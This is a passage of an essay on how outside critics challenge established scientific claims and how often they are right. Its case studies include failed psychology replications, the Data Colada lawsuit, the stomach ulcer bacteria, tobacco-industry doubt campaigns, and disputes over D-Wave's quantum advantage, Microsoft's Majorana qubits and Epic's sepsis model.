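Seven papers from one field are a small sample, and a citation does not always endorse a paper's most disputed claim. Branch showed this himself in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper* (2013), which examined citations of a 2006 paper on ocean life. The 2006 paper's press release highlighted a projection that every marine fishery would collapse by 2048, but only 11 per cent of the 664 citing papers mentioned the projection.

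Psychology offers a cleaner test, because large groups of laboratories have repeated some of its famous experiments. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) examined four cases in which a much larger repeat of a study found essentially no effect. One concerned "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. The original 1998 study had 67 participants and found a difference between groups of 2.05 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found a difference of 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero. In another case, a 1988 experiment, people rated cartoons 0.82 points funnier when a pen held between their teeth forced them to smile. When 17 laboratories repeated the experiment, the difference was 0.03 points.

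The team read articles that cited the original studies before and after the replications, and classified each citation as favourable, unfavourable or neither. Favourable citations of the cartoon study fell from 88 to 78 per cent, and unfavourable ones rose from zero to 7 per cent. For ego depletion, the favourable share fell only from 79 to 77 per cent. Most articles did not mention the new evidence. In 2019, only 18 per cent of those citing the 1998 ego-depletion study also cited the replication. For the cartoon study the figure was 41 per cent, up from 13 per cent two years earlier.

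Some authors may have had good reasons to keep believing the original findings. The ego-depletion laboratories, for example, had used a computer task in place of the original one. But of the 60 articles that cited both studies and still favoured the original, only 31 gave any argument. Across all the articles, the team counted 58 arguments in defence of the originals, 45 based on differences in method or conditions. Two were based on doubts about the skill of the people who had repeated the experiment, an objection Joseph Weber had also made to his critics.

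Four cases chosen for their prominence might be unusual. But *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, which covers 95 repeated psychology experiments, also reports little sign that scientists changed their citation habits afterwards.

Specialists can give up a claim long before people in neighbouring fields hear of any problem with it. Thousands of authors have cited the ego-depletion study, many of them only to support a passing remark about willpower. Physicists, by contrast, stopped citing Weber within a few years, probably because nearly everyone who wrote about gravitational-wave detectors belonged to the core set or knew its members.

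### After a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new idea triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tests a version of this claim. It compares small research areas in which an eminent life scientist had died while still active with similar areas whose eminent scientists were still alive.

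After a star scientist died, former collaborators published much less in the star's area, while other scientists published more. In a working-paper version covering 452 deaths, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that non-collaborators' output rose by 8.6 per cent on average. The additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many were by people new to the area. Outsiders entered only where they faced less hostility to outside ideas, and close-knit groups of the star's former colleagues could still keep them out.

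This supports a much weaker claim than Planck's. Outsiders did most of their work while the star was alive, and the newcomers often brought new ideas to the field's existing questions without trying to refute anybody. Still, the extra papers suggest that some capable people had stayed away from the field, and a count of published rebuttals would miss them.

### The lawsuit against Data Colada

A critic may also have to pay for lawyers. Leif Nelson, Joe Simmons and Uri Simonsohn are professors who write Data Colada, a blog about research methods. In 2021 they gave Harvard University evidence that someone had fabricated data in four studies co-authored by Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor known for her research on dishonesty. Harvard investigated for a year and a half, agreed with them, put Gino on unpaid leave and asked journals to retract the papers. The three then published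 their evidence in June 2023. Gino, who denies the allegations, sued them and Harvard for $25 million that August.

According to the GoFundMe page *Support Data Colada's Legal Defense*, Data Colada's members had worked on the investigation for more than 1,000 hours, and lawyers estimated that defending them would cost between $50,000 and $600,000. Their employers at first agreed to pay only part of this. Other scientists organised an appeal that raised $378,871 from 3,462 donors.

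The critics explain their legal argument in *Our (First?) Day In Court* (2024). They had shown readers the data and their analysis, then concluded that someone had altered the data. If a writer discloses the facts behind a conclusion, it counts as opinion, and an opinion cannot be defamatory. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, took neither side but urged the court to apply this rule rigorously. The critics also argued that Gino was a public figure, who would have to prove that they knew their statements were false or had been reckless about the truth.

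Judge Myong Joun dismissed Francesca Gino's claims against the Data Colada bloggers in September 2024. He treated Gino as a public figure and accepted that the bloggers had offered their own interpretation of evidence they had disclosed (Byrne, 2024, *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada*). But in July 2025 he refused to make Gino pay their legal expenses (Poets&Quants, 2025, *Francesca Gino Wins a Round in Her Continuing Courtroom Drama*).

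The lawsuit also made Harvard's 1,288-page investigation report public as a court document. The report included a comparison of one study's published data with the original file from Gino's survey account. Simmons (2024) found in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* that the differences between the two files matched what the bloggers had inferred from the published data alone. Outside critics who reconstruct an error can seldom check their reasoning so directly.

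Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. On 2 November 2026 Judge Joun ruled for the university on her eight remaining claims. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*, reports that Joun stressed he had not decided whether she committed misconduct. Later that month Gino asked him to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*. Harvard's defamation claim against her, which accuses her of giving the university a falsified dataset in her defence, is still before the court.

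The three bloggers kept publishing after the suit. Eight days after the November ruling, *Data Falsificada #5* (2026) presented what they describe as evidence of fraud in a fifth paper, from 2011. But they were tenured and well known, and had thousands of supporters. A graduate student with the same evidence and no appeal fund might have kept quiet, and nobody can count the criticisms that people decide not to publish.

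Companies can also sue critics, including people who test AI models. In June 2026 a scientist defeated defamation claims over research on the sweetener Splenda. *We need federal anti-SLAPP law* (2026), a legal blog post, quotes the court, which protected scientific conclusions if they were drawn from honest data, came with an accurate account of the data and methods, and addressed a question that scientists still legitimately dispute. (Anti-SLAPP laws let courts throw out suits meant to silence critics.) Critics who publish their data and explain each step are therefore safer in court, and their work is easier to check.

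### The stomach ulcer story

The best-known story of a persecuted outsider is about two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren. Most of its events happened, but the dates don't fit an account of long suppression. In the popular version, Marshall and Warren discovered that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, the medical establishment laughed at them, and Marshall had to drink the bacteria to prove the point.

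Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining in 1979. Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981, and in April 1982 they grew the microbe, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. They examined 100 patients and found it in all 13 who had an ulcer of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. Most specialists blamed ulcers on stomach acid, often made worse by stress, and doubted that bacteria could live in the stomach.

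In 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected Marshall's proposed conference talk, although it accepted 56 of the 67 proposals it received. But *The Lancet* printed letters from Marshall and Robin Warren that June and their full paper a year later. Microbiologists took an interest at a meeting in Brussels in September 1983, and laboratories in other countries soon found the same bacteria in patients with inflamed stomachs.

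Their early evidence showed only that the bacteria and the ulcers occurred together. The bacteria might have moved into tissue that was already damaged, and many healthy people carried them without ever getting an ulcer. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984 to answer the first objection. A biopsy beforehand had shown that his stomach was healthy, and about ten days after the drink it was inflamed and contained the bacteria. This supported the claim that the bacteria cause inflammation, but Marshall was only one person and did not develop an ulcer, so the experiment left open whether they cause ulcers.

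Trials could settle that by killing the bacteria and seeing whether the ulcers stayed away. Acid-reducing drugs healed most ulcers, but the ulcers usually came back once treatment stopped. In December 1988 Marshall, Warren and colleagues reported a trial of 100 patients with duodenal ulcers. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84 per cent of those who still had the bacteria after treatment, and in 21 per cent of those who did not. This was strong evidence, but the patients who got rid of the bacteria might have differed in other ways from those who did not, and some of the treatments contained bismuth, which might protect the stomach directly.

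A trial in Vienna, published in 1993, dealt with both problems. All 104 patients received an acid-reducing drug, and the researchers randomly assigned them to take either two antibiotics or placebos as well. Ulcers returned within a year in 8 per cent of the antibiotic group and 86 per cent of the placebo group. In February 1994 an NIH panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacteria. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

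Acceptance therefore took less than eleven years from the first letters and a little over five from the 1988 trial, while Alfred Wegener's supporters waited more than half a century. Some of the resistance was prejudice, and makers of profitable acid-reducing drugs had little reason to pay for trials of cheap antibiotics. But much of the delay came from running trials that followed patients for a year, and it was reasonable for specialists to want those trials before changing their treatment.

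Ordinary practice changed more slowly. In 1995, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, doctors still treated about three-quarters of American ulcer patients mainly with acid-reducing drugs and gave antibiotics to only about 5 per cent.

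## When the outside critics are wrong

Hardly anyone outside gastroenterology would remember Barry Marshall and Robin Warren if the bacteria they blamed for ulcers had turned out to be harmless. Because people tend to forget challengers who were wrong, outsiders seem to be right far more often than they are. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each challenge an established claim and 10 are right. If historians write about 8 of those 10 and about 2 of the 990 who were wrong, then 80 per cent of the challengers in the history books were right, compared with 1 per cent of all challengers.

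### How often challengers are right

Nobody knows how often outside critics turn out to be right. Campanario and Martin wrote to 41 dissidents, mostly in physics, who had science degrees, university posts or papers in mainstream journals. Their survey can't give a success rate, because they were studying how dissidents find money and get published. They left out anyone who had since won recognition and did not judge whether the others were right. The survey shows that people with good credentials reject even very well-tested theories. Some of these dissidents accept quantum theory and reject relativity, while others do the opposite, so at most one of the two groups can be right about both theories.

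Only a few of the dissidents described serious damage to their careers, and most had simply been ignored. Campanario and Martin add that most dissidents seem to meet the same sorts of obstacles whether or not they are eventually vindicated. If right and wrong challengers are equally likely to be rejected, a rejection does not change the probability that the challenger is right.

The Galileo gambit is the mistake of treating mockery or rejection as evidence for a theory. Browne and Kavanagh, in *You're probably not Galileo* (2021), discuss the biologists Heather Heying and Bret Weinstein, who promoted the drug ivermectin against COVID-19. Heying compared their contrarian theories to the work of Galileo and Pasteur, though she acknowledged that for every Pasteur there must be thousands whose ideas failed. Large randomised trials later found no meaningful benefit from ivermectin.

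Even the famous cases are often exaggerated. A popular internet list of scientists who were ridiculed and then vindicated includes Svante Arrhenius, whose examiners in Uppsala thought little of his thesis. But the leading chemist Wilhelm Ostwald was so impressed by it that he travelled to Uppsala to recruit Arrhenius. Christian Doppler is also on the list, although another scientist confirmed his effect within a few years and he ended his career heading a physics institute in Vienna. Francis Crick and James Watson were told to stop working on DNA because of academic politics, not because anyone found their ideas absurd.

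Of the first ten entries, only two fit the story well. Other physicists ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas for about thirty years, and geologists long resisted J Harlen Bretz's claim that enormous floods had carved the landscape of eastern Washington State. Two more entries fit in part. Since everyone on the list was right, the list can't show how often challengers are right, but it suggests that good ideas usually meet less resistance than the story implies.

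A narrow challenge is also more likely to be right than a sweeping one. Thomas Herndon's claim that one economics paper had averaged its figures badly was much more likely to be true than a claim that relativity is false.

### Manufactured doubt

Many critics who turn out to be wrong believe what they say. Others take part in a deliberate effort to delay regulation, which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). One of the book's main figures is Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. He advised the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds on medical research, then helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which promoted doubts about climate change. A company that uses this strategy doesn't need to prove that its product is safe, because regulators may wait as long as the question seems open.

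In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had up to twice the lung cancer risk of those married to non-smokers. In *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* (2002), Hong and Bero used internal company documents, released through lawsuits, to trace the industry's plan for a study to counter his.

The companies wanted Japanese researchers because they thought a rebuttal from anywhere else would lack credibility. Eiji Yano and Jun Kagawa, two researchers in Tokyo, had applied to an industry-funded research centre for money. The companies decided to pay for the study themselves, using a version of their proposal that industry officials had edited. Chris Proctor, chief scientist at British American Tobacco, was to be the "behind-the-scenes" director. The companies' law firm received $30,000 to manage the project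 and marked the edited proposal as confidential legal work, which protected it from disclosure.

The first draft of the paper listed only Yano and Kagawa as authors. From the third draft on, the sole author was Peter Lee, an industry consultant whose fee was $5,000. In 1993 Lee agreed to submit the paper to a journal but waited for the companies' final approval.

The study tested the urine of 400 married women for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Of the 106 who said they had never smoked, 22 appeared to be smokers. This was a reasonable objection to raise, because smokers tend to marry smokers. If more of the smokers' wives in Hirayama's study had hidden their own smoking, they would have had more lung cancer even if their husbands' smoke was harmless. Suppose that smoking multiplies a woman's risk by four, that a fraction *a* of the supposedly non-smoking wives of smokers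 really smoke, and that a fraction *b* of the other wives do. The apparent effect of the husband's smoke is then:

apparent relative risk = (1 + 3a) ÷ (1 + 3b)

The study's overall figure of 22 in 106, or 21 per cent, does not determine this ratio, which depends on the share of women in each group who hid their smoking. If that share is 21 per cent among both smokers' wives and the other women, the ratio is 1 and there is no false effect. If the shares are 30 and 12 per cent, the ratio is 1.4. To produce the doubling Hirayama found, with groups of equal size, about 39 per cent of smokers' wives and only 3 per cent of the others would have to have hidden their smoking. Hidden smoking could therefore have inflated his result, but it could have explained the whole result only if nearly all the women who hid their smoking had husbands who smoked.

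Lee's paper nevertheless concluded that studies like Hirayama's had "little scientific basis". It emphasised an error that would exaggerate the danger, but such studies can also understate it, because some wives of non-smokers breathe other people's smoke at work or elsewhere. This makes them more like smokers' wives, so the effect of a husband's smoke looks smaller.

The industry also tried to change the standard of proof. PR Watch's *Tobacco Industry Sponsors "Sound Science"* quotes research by Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz on Philip Morris's campaign for "good epidemiological practices". They found that the version planned for Europe would have made it impossible to conclude that secondhand smoke causes disease. For example, if the true increase in risk were 25 per cent, a rule that disregarded any increase smaller than a doubling would prevent that conclusion however large the study, because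 a larger study would only measure the 25 per cent more precisely.

The attack on Hirayama failed. *Japanese Legacy Cohorts* describes a Greek and an American study from the same period that also found a higher risk, although the American increase was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In 2006 a US judge found "overwhelming evidence" that the tobacco companies had broken racketeering laws, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*.

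### Can a rule identify harmful dissent?

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, reject motive as a test, so on their view hidden funding and a desired result are not enough to condemn the Japanese study. Honest scientists often set out to get a particular result, and a desire for money or fame can lead them to try useful ideas that others neglect. Motives are also hard to prove. Lee, for instance, told the companies that misreported smoking was just about the most important question in the field, and he may have believed it.

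Biddle and Leuschner start instead from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. If a regulator wrongly decides that a chemical is dangerous, its manufacturer suffers most. They call this a producer risk. If the regulator wrongly decides that it is safe, the public suffers most, which is a public risk. They argue that dissent from a hypothesis harms the growth of knowledge if all of these are true:

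1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaks an established scientific standard.
3. It avoids producer risks at the expense of public risks.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Bisphenol A is a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen. Ninety per cent of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harm, but no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, which broke toxicologists' rule that test animals must be able to respond to the substance.

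Bad research about relativity does little damage because physicists can ignore it, but climate scientists often have to answer the same objections repeatedly, sometimes before Congress. Biddle and Leuschner also suspect that fear of attack makes these scientists understate their findings. Their evidence for this is weaker because it relies partly on remarks by a few scientists, and ordinary caution could also explain the understatement.

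A 1998 graph by Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes showed the temperature of the northern hemisphere since 1400. It became known as the hockey stick because of its sharp rise in the twentieth century. Mann's team had used a statistical method to reduce many tree-ring records to a few main patterns. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, argued in 2005 that the shape came from measuring the records against their twentieth-century average instead of their average since 1400. When they used the longer average, the hockey stick disappeared. But they had kept too few patterns, which left out the one that showed the warming.

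Biddle and Leuschner are too harsh in treating this as a breach of standards and the criticism as baseless. McIntyre and McKitrick had found a real fault but were wrong about how much it mattered. In 2006, a National Academy of Sciences panel agreed that the team's averaging method could create a false trend, but found that this had little effect on the final graph. The panel had high confidence in the temperature record for the past 400 years and less before that.

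Politicians then used their work in a way that does fit Biddle and Leuschner's description. In 2005 Joe Barton, who chaired a US House committee, demanded Mann's computer code, which a critic could reasonably want, but also lists of his funders and the names of people who had reviewed a United Nations climate report. Barton implied, incorrectly, that he could compel Mann to answer. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* argues that the central features of harmful dissent are skewed science and effective public dissemination, and that severe consequences are only a contributing factor. On that account, people who spread a faulty study share responsibility for the harm.

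De Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), think all the proposed criteria fail. Furman, reviewing the book, gives two of their examples. Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety, had investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the UN's climate panel, had investments in alternative energy. A rule that excluded anyone with a financial interest would therefore exclude some defenders of the mainstream view as well as critics. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's earlier paper, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, calls it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent in order to protect public policy.

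They have a point, because people do punish useful critics. Michael Siegel testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, but he also objected when anti-smoking groups exaggerated how quickly secondhand smoke harms the heart. He writes in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* (2007) that opponents accused him of taking tobacco money and that he was expelled from a discussion list. *The Science Police*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a biodiversity paper whose reviewer admitted that the authors had been careful but feared that the media would misreport it. *Nature* rejected the paper, but another journal soon published it without confusing the public.

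The four conditions do not work very well on the tobacco study either. Three clearly apply, but it is less clear that the study met the fourth by breaking a scientific standard. Testing urine for cotinine was a sensible method, and readers at the time could not see the worst misconduct, which was the concealed director and the companies' control over publication. The conditions would have given a firm answer only after the lawsuits.

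Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, who exposed the errors in Duke University's cancer research, would pass the test because they had broken no standard. But a hospital manager who asked Duke in early 2010 would have heard that outside reviewers had approved the research. Whoever applies the conditions has to decide which side broke the standards, and the two sides often disagree about that.

Biddle and Leuschner's conditions also miss some very harmful dissent. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki distrusted mainstream AIDS research and turned to scientists outside it, which led to about 330,000 avoidable deaths, according to Furman. The case doesn't meet the condition that the risks fall on different people, because patients would have suffered from either mistake, by taking unnecessary drugs or by going without drugs they needed. Biddle and Leuschner can reply that they never claimed to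 identify every case. Their conditions help explain how dissent does harm, but nobody should use them to decide who gets a hearing.

### Signs a non-specialist can check

Browne and Kavanagh advise lay readers to look at a critic's expertise and track record. Their advice is sensible for claims about viruses, but it would have counted against Herndon, who was a student, and Nicholas Brown, who was new to psychology when he challenged the positivity ratio. Checking the criticism itself is usually more informative.

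Naming a specific error separates a critic from people who say only that a field is corrupt, but it does little to show that the critic is right. Baggerly and Coombes identified shifted rows and swapped labels. Lee's paper also named a specific error, as did McIntyre and McKitrick, and some mistaken critics of AI models have been just as precise. It is more useful to ask how much the result would change if the critic were right.

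Disclosure of funding is a surprisingly weak test. Lee's paper would have passed it, because it acknowledged support from "several companies of the tobacco industry", but readers needed to know who had designed the study and who could stop its publication. Money can also favour the established view. *Dissent in science* gives the example of pesticide makers who fund research into pesticides.

Outside critics are easier to check when they share their data and methods. Baggerly and Coombes worked from public data, and McIntyre and McKitrick published their computer code, which helped other researchers find out what was right and wrong in their argument. The tobacco study's questionnaire and drafts came out only through litigation. A critic who shares such material is willing to be checked, but may still be wrong.

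Readers can also ask what result would have embarrassed the critic. Rosie Redfield announced her arsenic tests in advance, so any failure would have been public. McIntyre and McKitrick's argument implied that the hockey stick would disappear under a proper analysis, but it remained when other researchers tested this. The tobacco companies took no such risk, because they could withhold unwelcome results. Of the five signs, this one separates these cases best, though many good criticisms, such as Herndon's, are about a past calculation and involve no prediction.

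How a critic responds to replies is nearly as informative, but that response can take years to appear. Marshall and Warren answered objections with new evidence, and Baggerly and Coombes kept checking Duke's data during its review. By contrast, a report that Barton commissioned on the hockey stick repeated McIntyre and McKitrick's conclusions without addressing the pattern they had discarded.

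## Testing companies' claims before frontier AI

The tobacco companies could suppress an unwelcome study because they had paid for it. A company that makes a machine or a program has even more control, because it may own every working copy of the product it makes claims about. Rosie Redfield could ask for a sample of the arsenic microbe and grow it herself, but outsiders can't reproduce a quantum processor that way. They have still tested products from D-Wave, Microsoft and the medical software company Epic, in a different way each time.

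### D-Wave's quantum computers

D-Wave sells quantum annealers, machines built for a type of problem called a spin glass. Each of N variables, or spins, is either +1 or −1, and each linked pair has a coupling J that favours equal or opposite values. The task is to find the values of the spins, s, that give the lowest energy:

E = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j

The couplings conflict, so no arrangement satisfies them all, and the time an ordinary computer needs to find the lowest-energy arrangement rises steeply with N. An annealer represents each spin by a qubit, a quantum element with two states. At first, a magnetic field keeps every qubit in a mixture of both states. The machine then gradually weakens the field and strengthens the couplings, and the qubits may settle into the lowest-energy arrangement.

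An early test had favoured D-Wave's machine, but it compared the machine with general-purpose software running on a single processor core. *Defining and detecting quantum speedup* (Rønnow, Wang and colleagues, 2014) compared a D-Wave Two with programs written for spin glasses. The machine was at the University of Southern California, and 503 of its 512 qubits worked. Two of the paper's nine authors worked for Google and one for Microsoft, and both companies had their own quantum computing projects.

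The group defined the speed-up for problems of size N as the time a classical computer takes divided by the time the quantum machine takes:

S(N) = C(N) ÷ Q(N)

The answer depends on which classical program is used to measure C(N). If that program is proven to be the fastest possible, a speed-up over it is permanent, but such proofs are rare. A speed-up over the best known program lasts only until somebody writes a better one. Rønnow and colleagues tested the more modest claim that the machine beat ordinary computers running programs with the same general approach. One such program, simulated annealing, flips spins at random and accepts fewer flips that worsen the solution as an imaginary temperature falls.

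Neither method finds the answer every time. The group therefore measured how long each took to find it at least once with 99 per cent probability. If a single run succeeds with probability *s*, the number of runs required is:

R = log(1 − 0.99) ÷ log(1 − s)

At a success rate of 5 per cent, that is 90 runs. Each run on the D-Wave machine took 20 microseconds, so the total would be 1.8 milliseconds.

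The machine's 20-microsecond minimum was longer than ideal for every problem that fitted on the chip. The machine wasted the most time on small problems, so its total time appeared to grow slowly with problem size, which could look like a quantum advantage. The group produced a fake speed-up in the same way with a program on an ordinary computer.

Even with this bias in its favour, the machine showed no speed-up across the whole set of problems. On individual problems it was sometimes ten times faster than simulated annealing, but in many cases it was at least 100 times slower. There was a hint of an advantage on problems with the simplest couplings, but the fixed run time could also explain it. The group accepted that the machine might do better on other kinds of problem.

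D-Wave's next big claim was about a different task, simulating how a quantum magnet behaves during a sudden change. King, Nocera and colleagues (2024), in *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, ran a newer annealer for only billionths of a second, too briefly for the qubits to settle. *Science* published the work in 2025. In a statement to investors, D-Wave (2026) repeated the paper's estimate that one standard classical method would take nearly a million years on the Frontier supercomputer to match the largest simulations.

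Critics didn't need a D-Wave machine to challenge this, because the company had published its test problems and reference results. Both sides measured the correlation between each pair of qubits, which is the average product of their final values. They then calculated an error:

error = √(Σ(c − c̃)² ÷ Σc̃²)

Here *c* is the correlation from the method under test, and *c̃* is a trusted value from a slow classical calculation that is feasible only for small systems. *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes the annealer's agreement with the trusted values on these small systems as excellent.

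Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, ran the same problems on ordinary computers. A full description of 64 qubits requires 2^64 numbers, about 18 billion billion. A tensor network instead stores a small table for each qubit and links it to the tables of its neighbours. This works well as long as distant qubits are only weakly correlated. The errors were smaller than the annealer's on a two-dimensional cylinder and a three-dimensional diamond lattice, and about the same on a cubic lattice. One of the calculations took two hours on a laptop, according to Scientific American. Days later, Mauron and Carleo (2025), in *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*, reported similar accuracy on the diamond lattice using another classical method.

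D-Wave's researchers replied in April 2025. King, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in their *Comment on* the tensor-network paper, pointed out that they had never claimed two-dimensional problems were beyond classical computers. The critics had also skipped the largest three-dimensional problems, the longest runs, and the problems whose couplings were all +1 or −1, in which correlations spread fastest. They had not tried the "biclique" layout, where each qubit in one half of the system connects to many in the other. Nor had they calculated a statistic that requires correlations among four qubits at a time. The reply estimated that this would take hundreds of thousands of processor-years, which is easy to check. There are about 4.3 billion ways to choose four qubits from 567. At 15.5 seconds each, for 300 problems, the total is:

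4.3 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 300 ≈ 2 × 10¹³ seconds, or about 630,000 years

But this assumes that the classical program works out every combination separately. The reply admitted that sampling might be faster, and that the new work did "narrow the parameter space" in which the annealer was ahead.

Classical methods have since covered more of the omitted problems. In June 2026 Dries Sels, a co-author of the tensor-network paper, published *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses*, which reproduced the expected behaviour of biclique systems, including the four-qubit statistic, with little computation. Sels left out D-Wave's use of paired qubits because he considered it a peculiarity of the machine.

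A month later, Krinitsin, Alert and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation"*, found that D-Wave's comparison made a neural-network method look worse than it was. The comparison estimated each correlation from a million random samples, which leaves noise of about 1 ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.001. Many correlations between distant qubits were smaller than that, so much of the method's apparent error was sampling noise. When they allowed for this noise, the method beat the annealer, although they tested only one problem on the simplest lattice. The annealer's figures also came from a million samples, so a fair comparison has to remove the noise from both sides.

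The broadest test so far comes from Roeland Wiersema, a co-author of the *Science* paper who now works at the Flatiron Institute, as do several of the tensor-network authors. *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, 2026) roughly matched the annealer's accuracy on all four types of lattice tested, though it had more difficulty with the larger cubic ones. On a biclique problem with 72 qubits, the simulation and the annealer differed by about 7.6 per cent. A noisy chip and an approximate program are unlikely to make the same errors, so their agreement is also good evidence that the annealer works as D-Wave says.

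These simulations took hundreds of hours on graphics processors, while the annealer took seconds. The computation needed for the slowest step grows as N⁶, so doubling the number of qubits multiplies it by 64, and the largest problems still can't be simulated this way. Wiersema did not try the +1 and −1 couplings either.

D-Wave's chief executive, Alan Baratz, said in May 2026 that overturning the result would require reproducing all of it, including the hardest cases. That standard is fair for a claim about the hardest cases, but the 2024 version concluded that "no known approach" could match the annealer's accuracy in a reasonable time. This is no longer true for many of the smaller problems it covered. The claim now holds only for the largest and most strongly coupled problems, and a better program could narrow it further.

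### Microsoft's Majorana qubits

In Microsoft's case, the dispute is about whether the company has made what it claims. Ordinary qubits lose their information quickly because heat and stray fields disturb them. Microsoft wants to store information in Majorana zero modes, a pair of states at opposite ends of a superconducting wire. Because the two ends hold the information jointly, a disturbance at one end should not destroy it. Physicists call a wire with these states topological, but imperfections in an ordinary wire can produce very similar electrical signals.

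In 2018 a group at Delft University of Technology, working with Microsoft, reported in *Nature* that the conductance of such a wire levelled off at exactly the value theory predicts for a Majorana mode. Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, physicists who had both worked at Delft, asked the group for its unpublished measurements. The fuller data included readings that did not fit the plateau. The group retracted the paper in 2021, conceding that it could no longer claim to have seen the effect.

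Microsoft had meanwhile proposed a standard test, the topological gap protocol, which was supposed to give an unbiased yes or no. In 2023 the company reported that several devices had passed, and it released the data and code. Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, used both to examine the test in *Comment on "InAs-Al hybrid devices passing the topological gap protocol"* (2025).

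The test looks for a gap, a range of energies at which no current can cross the wire. Real readings never stay at exactly zero, so the program treats anything below about 5 per cent of the largest reading as zero. Microsoft's paper said the largest reading came from high voltages only. Legg found that the code took the largest reading anywhere in the data, so the result could depend on how much data the experimenters recorded. For example, if the largest reading is 100, the threshold is 5, and a leftover signal of 4 counts as zero. If the data did not include the 100 and the largest reading were 60, the threshold would be 3, so the same signal would count as current and the gap would disappear.

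Microsoft's Device B, for example, passed when the data covered magnetic fields from 1.4 to 2.8 tesla. It failed when Legg used only the data from 1.8 to 2.8 tesla, although that range still included the supposedly topological region at about 2 tesla. The widths of the published ranges varied without explanation, from 0.4 tesla for one device to 2 tesla for another.

Microsoft had also tried the test on simulated wires and reported no false positives. From this it calculated that a device that passed had less than an 8 per cent chance of not being topological. Legg found that the simulations had used a different version of the program from the one used on the real devices. With the version for real devices, false positives appeared. Microsoft also counted a region as correctly identified if even one point in it was topological, under a loose criterion that 37.7 per cent of all the simulated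 conditions met.

Legg's analysis removes most of the reason to think that a device that passed the test probably has Majorana modes, though it doesn't show that the devices lack them. This matters for Microsoft's later claims, including those in a 2025 *Nature* paper, because the company used the same test to tune the devices behind them.

In June 2026 *Nature* published Legg's criticism and Microsoft's reply. Howlett (2026), in *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up*, reports Legg's view that the supposed qubit might simply be noise. Chetan Nayak, who runs Microsoft's quantum hardware work, said the company stood by its results. He added that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had examined public and proprietary results and moved Microsoft into the final phase of a programme that assesses quantum computers. Frolov said the *Nature* paper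 had "no scientific value" and probably needed to be retracted. That goes further than a faulty test can justify, because a claim the test fails to prove may still be true. The DARPA review is some evidence in Microsoft's favour, but other physicists can't see the proprietary results or check how the reviewers weighed them.

Three weeks before this exchange, Microsoft announced a new chip, Majorana 2. *Microsoft's latest quantum chip is 1,000 times more reliable than its predecessor* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports the company's claim that the chip keeps its quantum state for an average of 20 seconds, compared with milliseconds for conventional chips. Microsoft's paper describes the 20 seconds as a parity lifetime, the time before the number of electrons in the device switches between even and odd. A useful qubit must also preserve combinations of its two states. Ordinary superconducting devices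 can hold their parity too, so the figure does not settle whether the chip contains Majorana modes.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic supplies many American hospitals with electronic medical records and a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so a reliable warning would be valuable. Hospitals already using the model can test it without asking Epic for access, by comparing its scores with what later happened to the patients.

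Testers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one of the best-known outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests of that version ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 (good).

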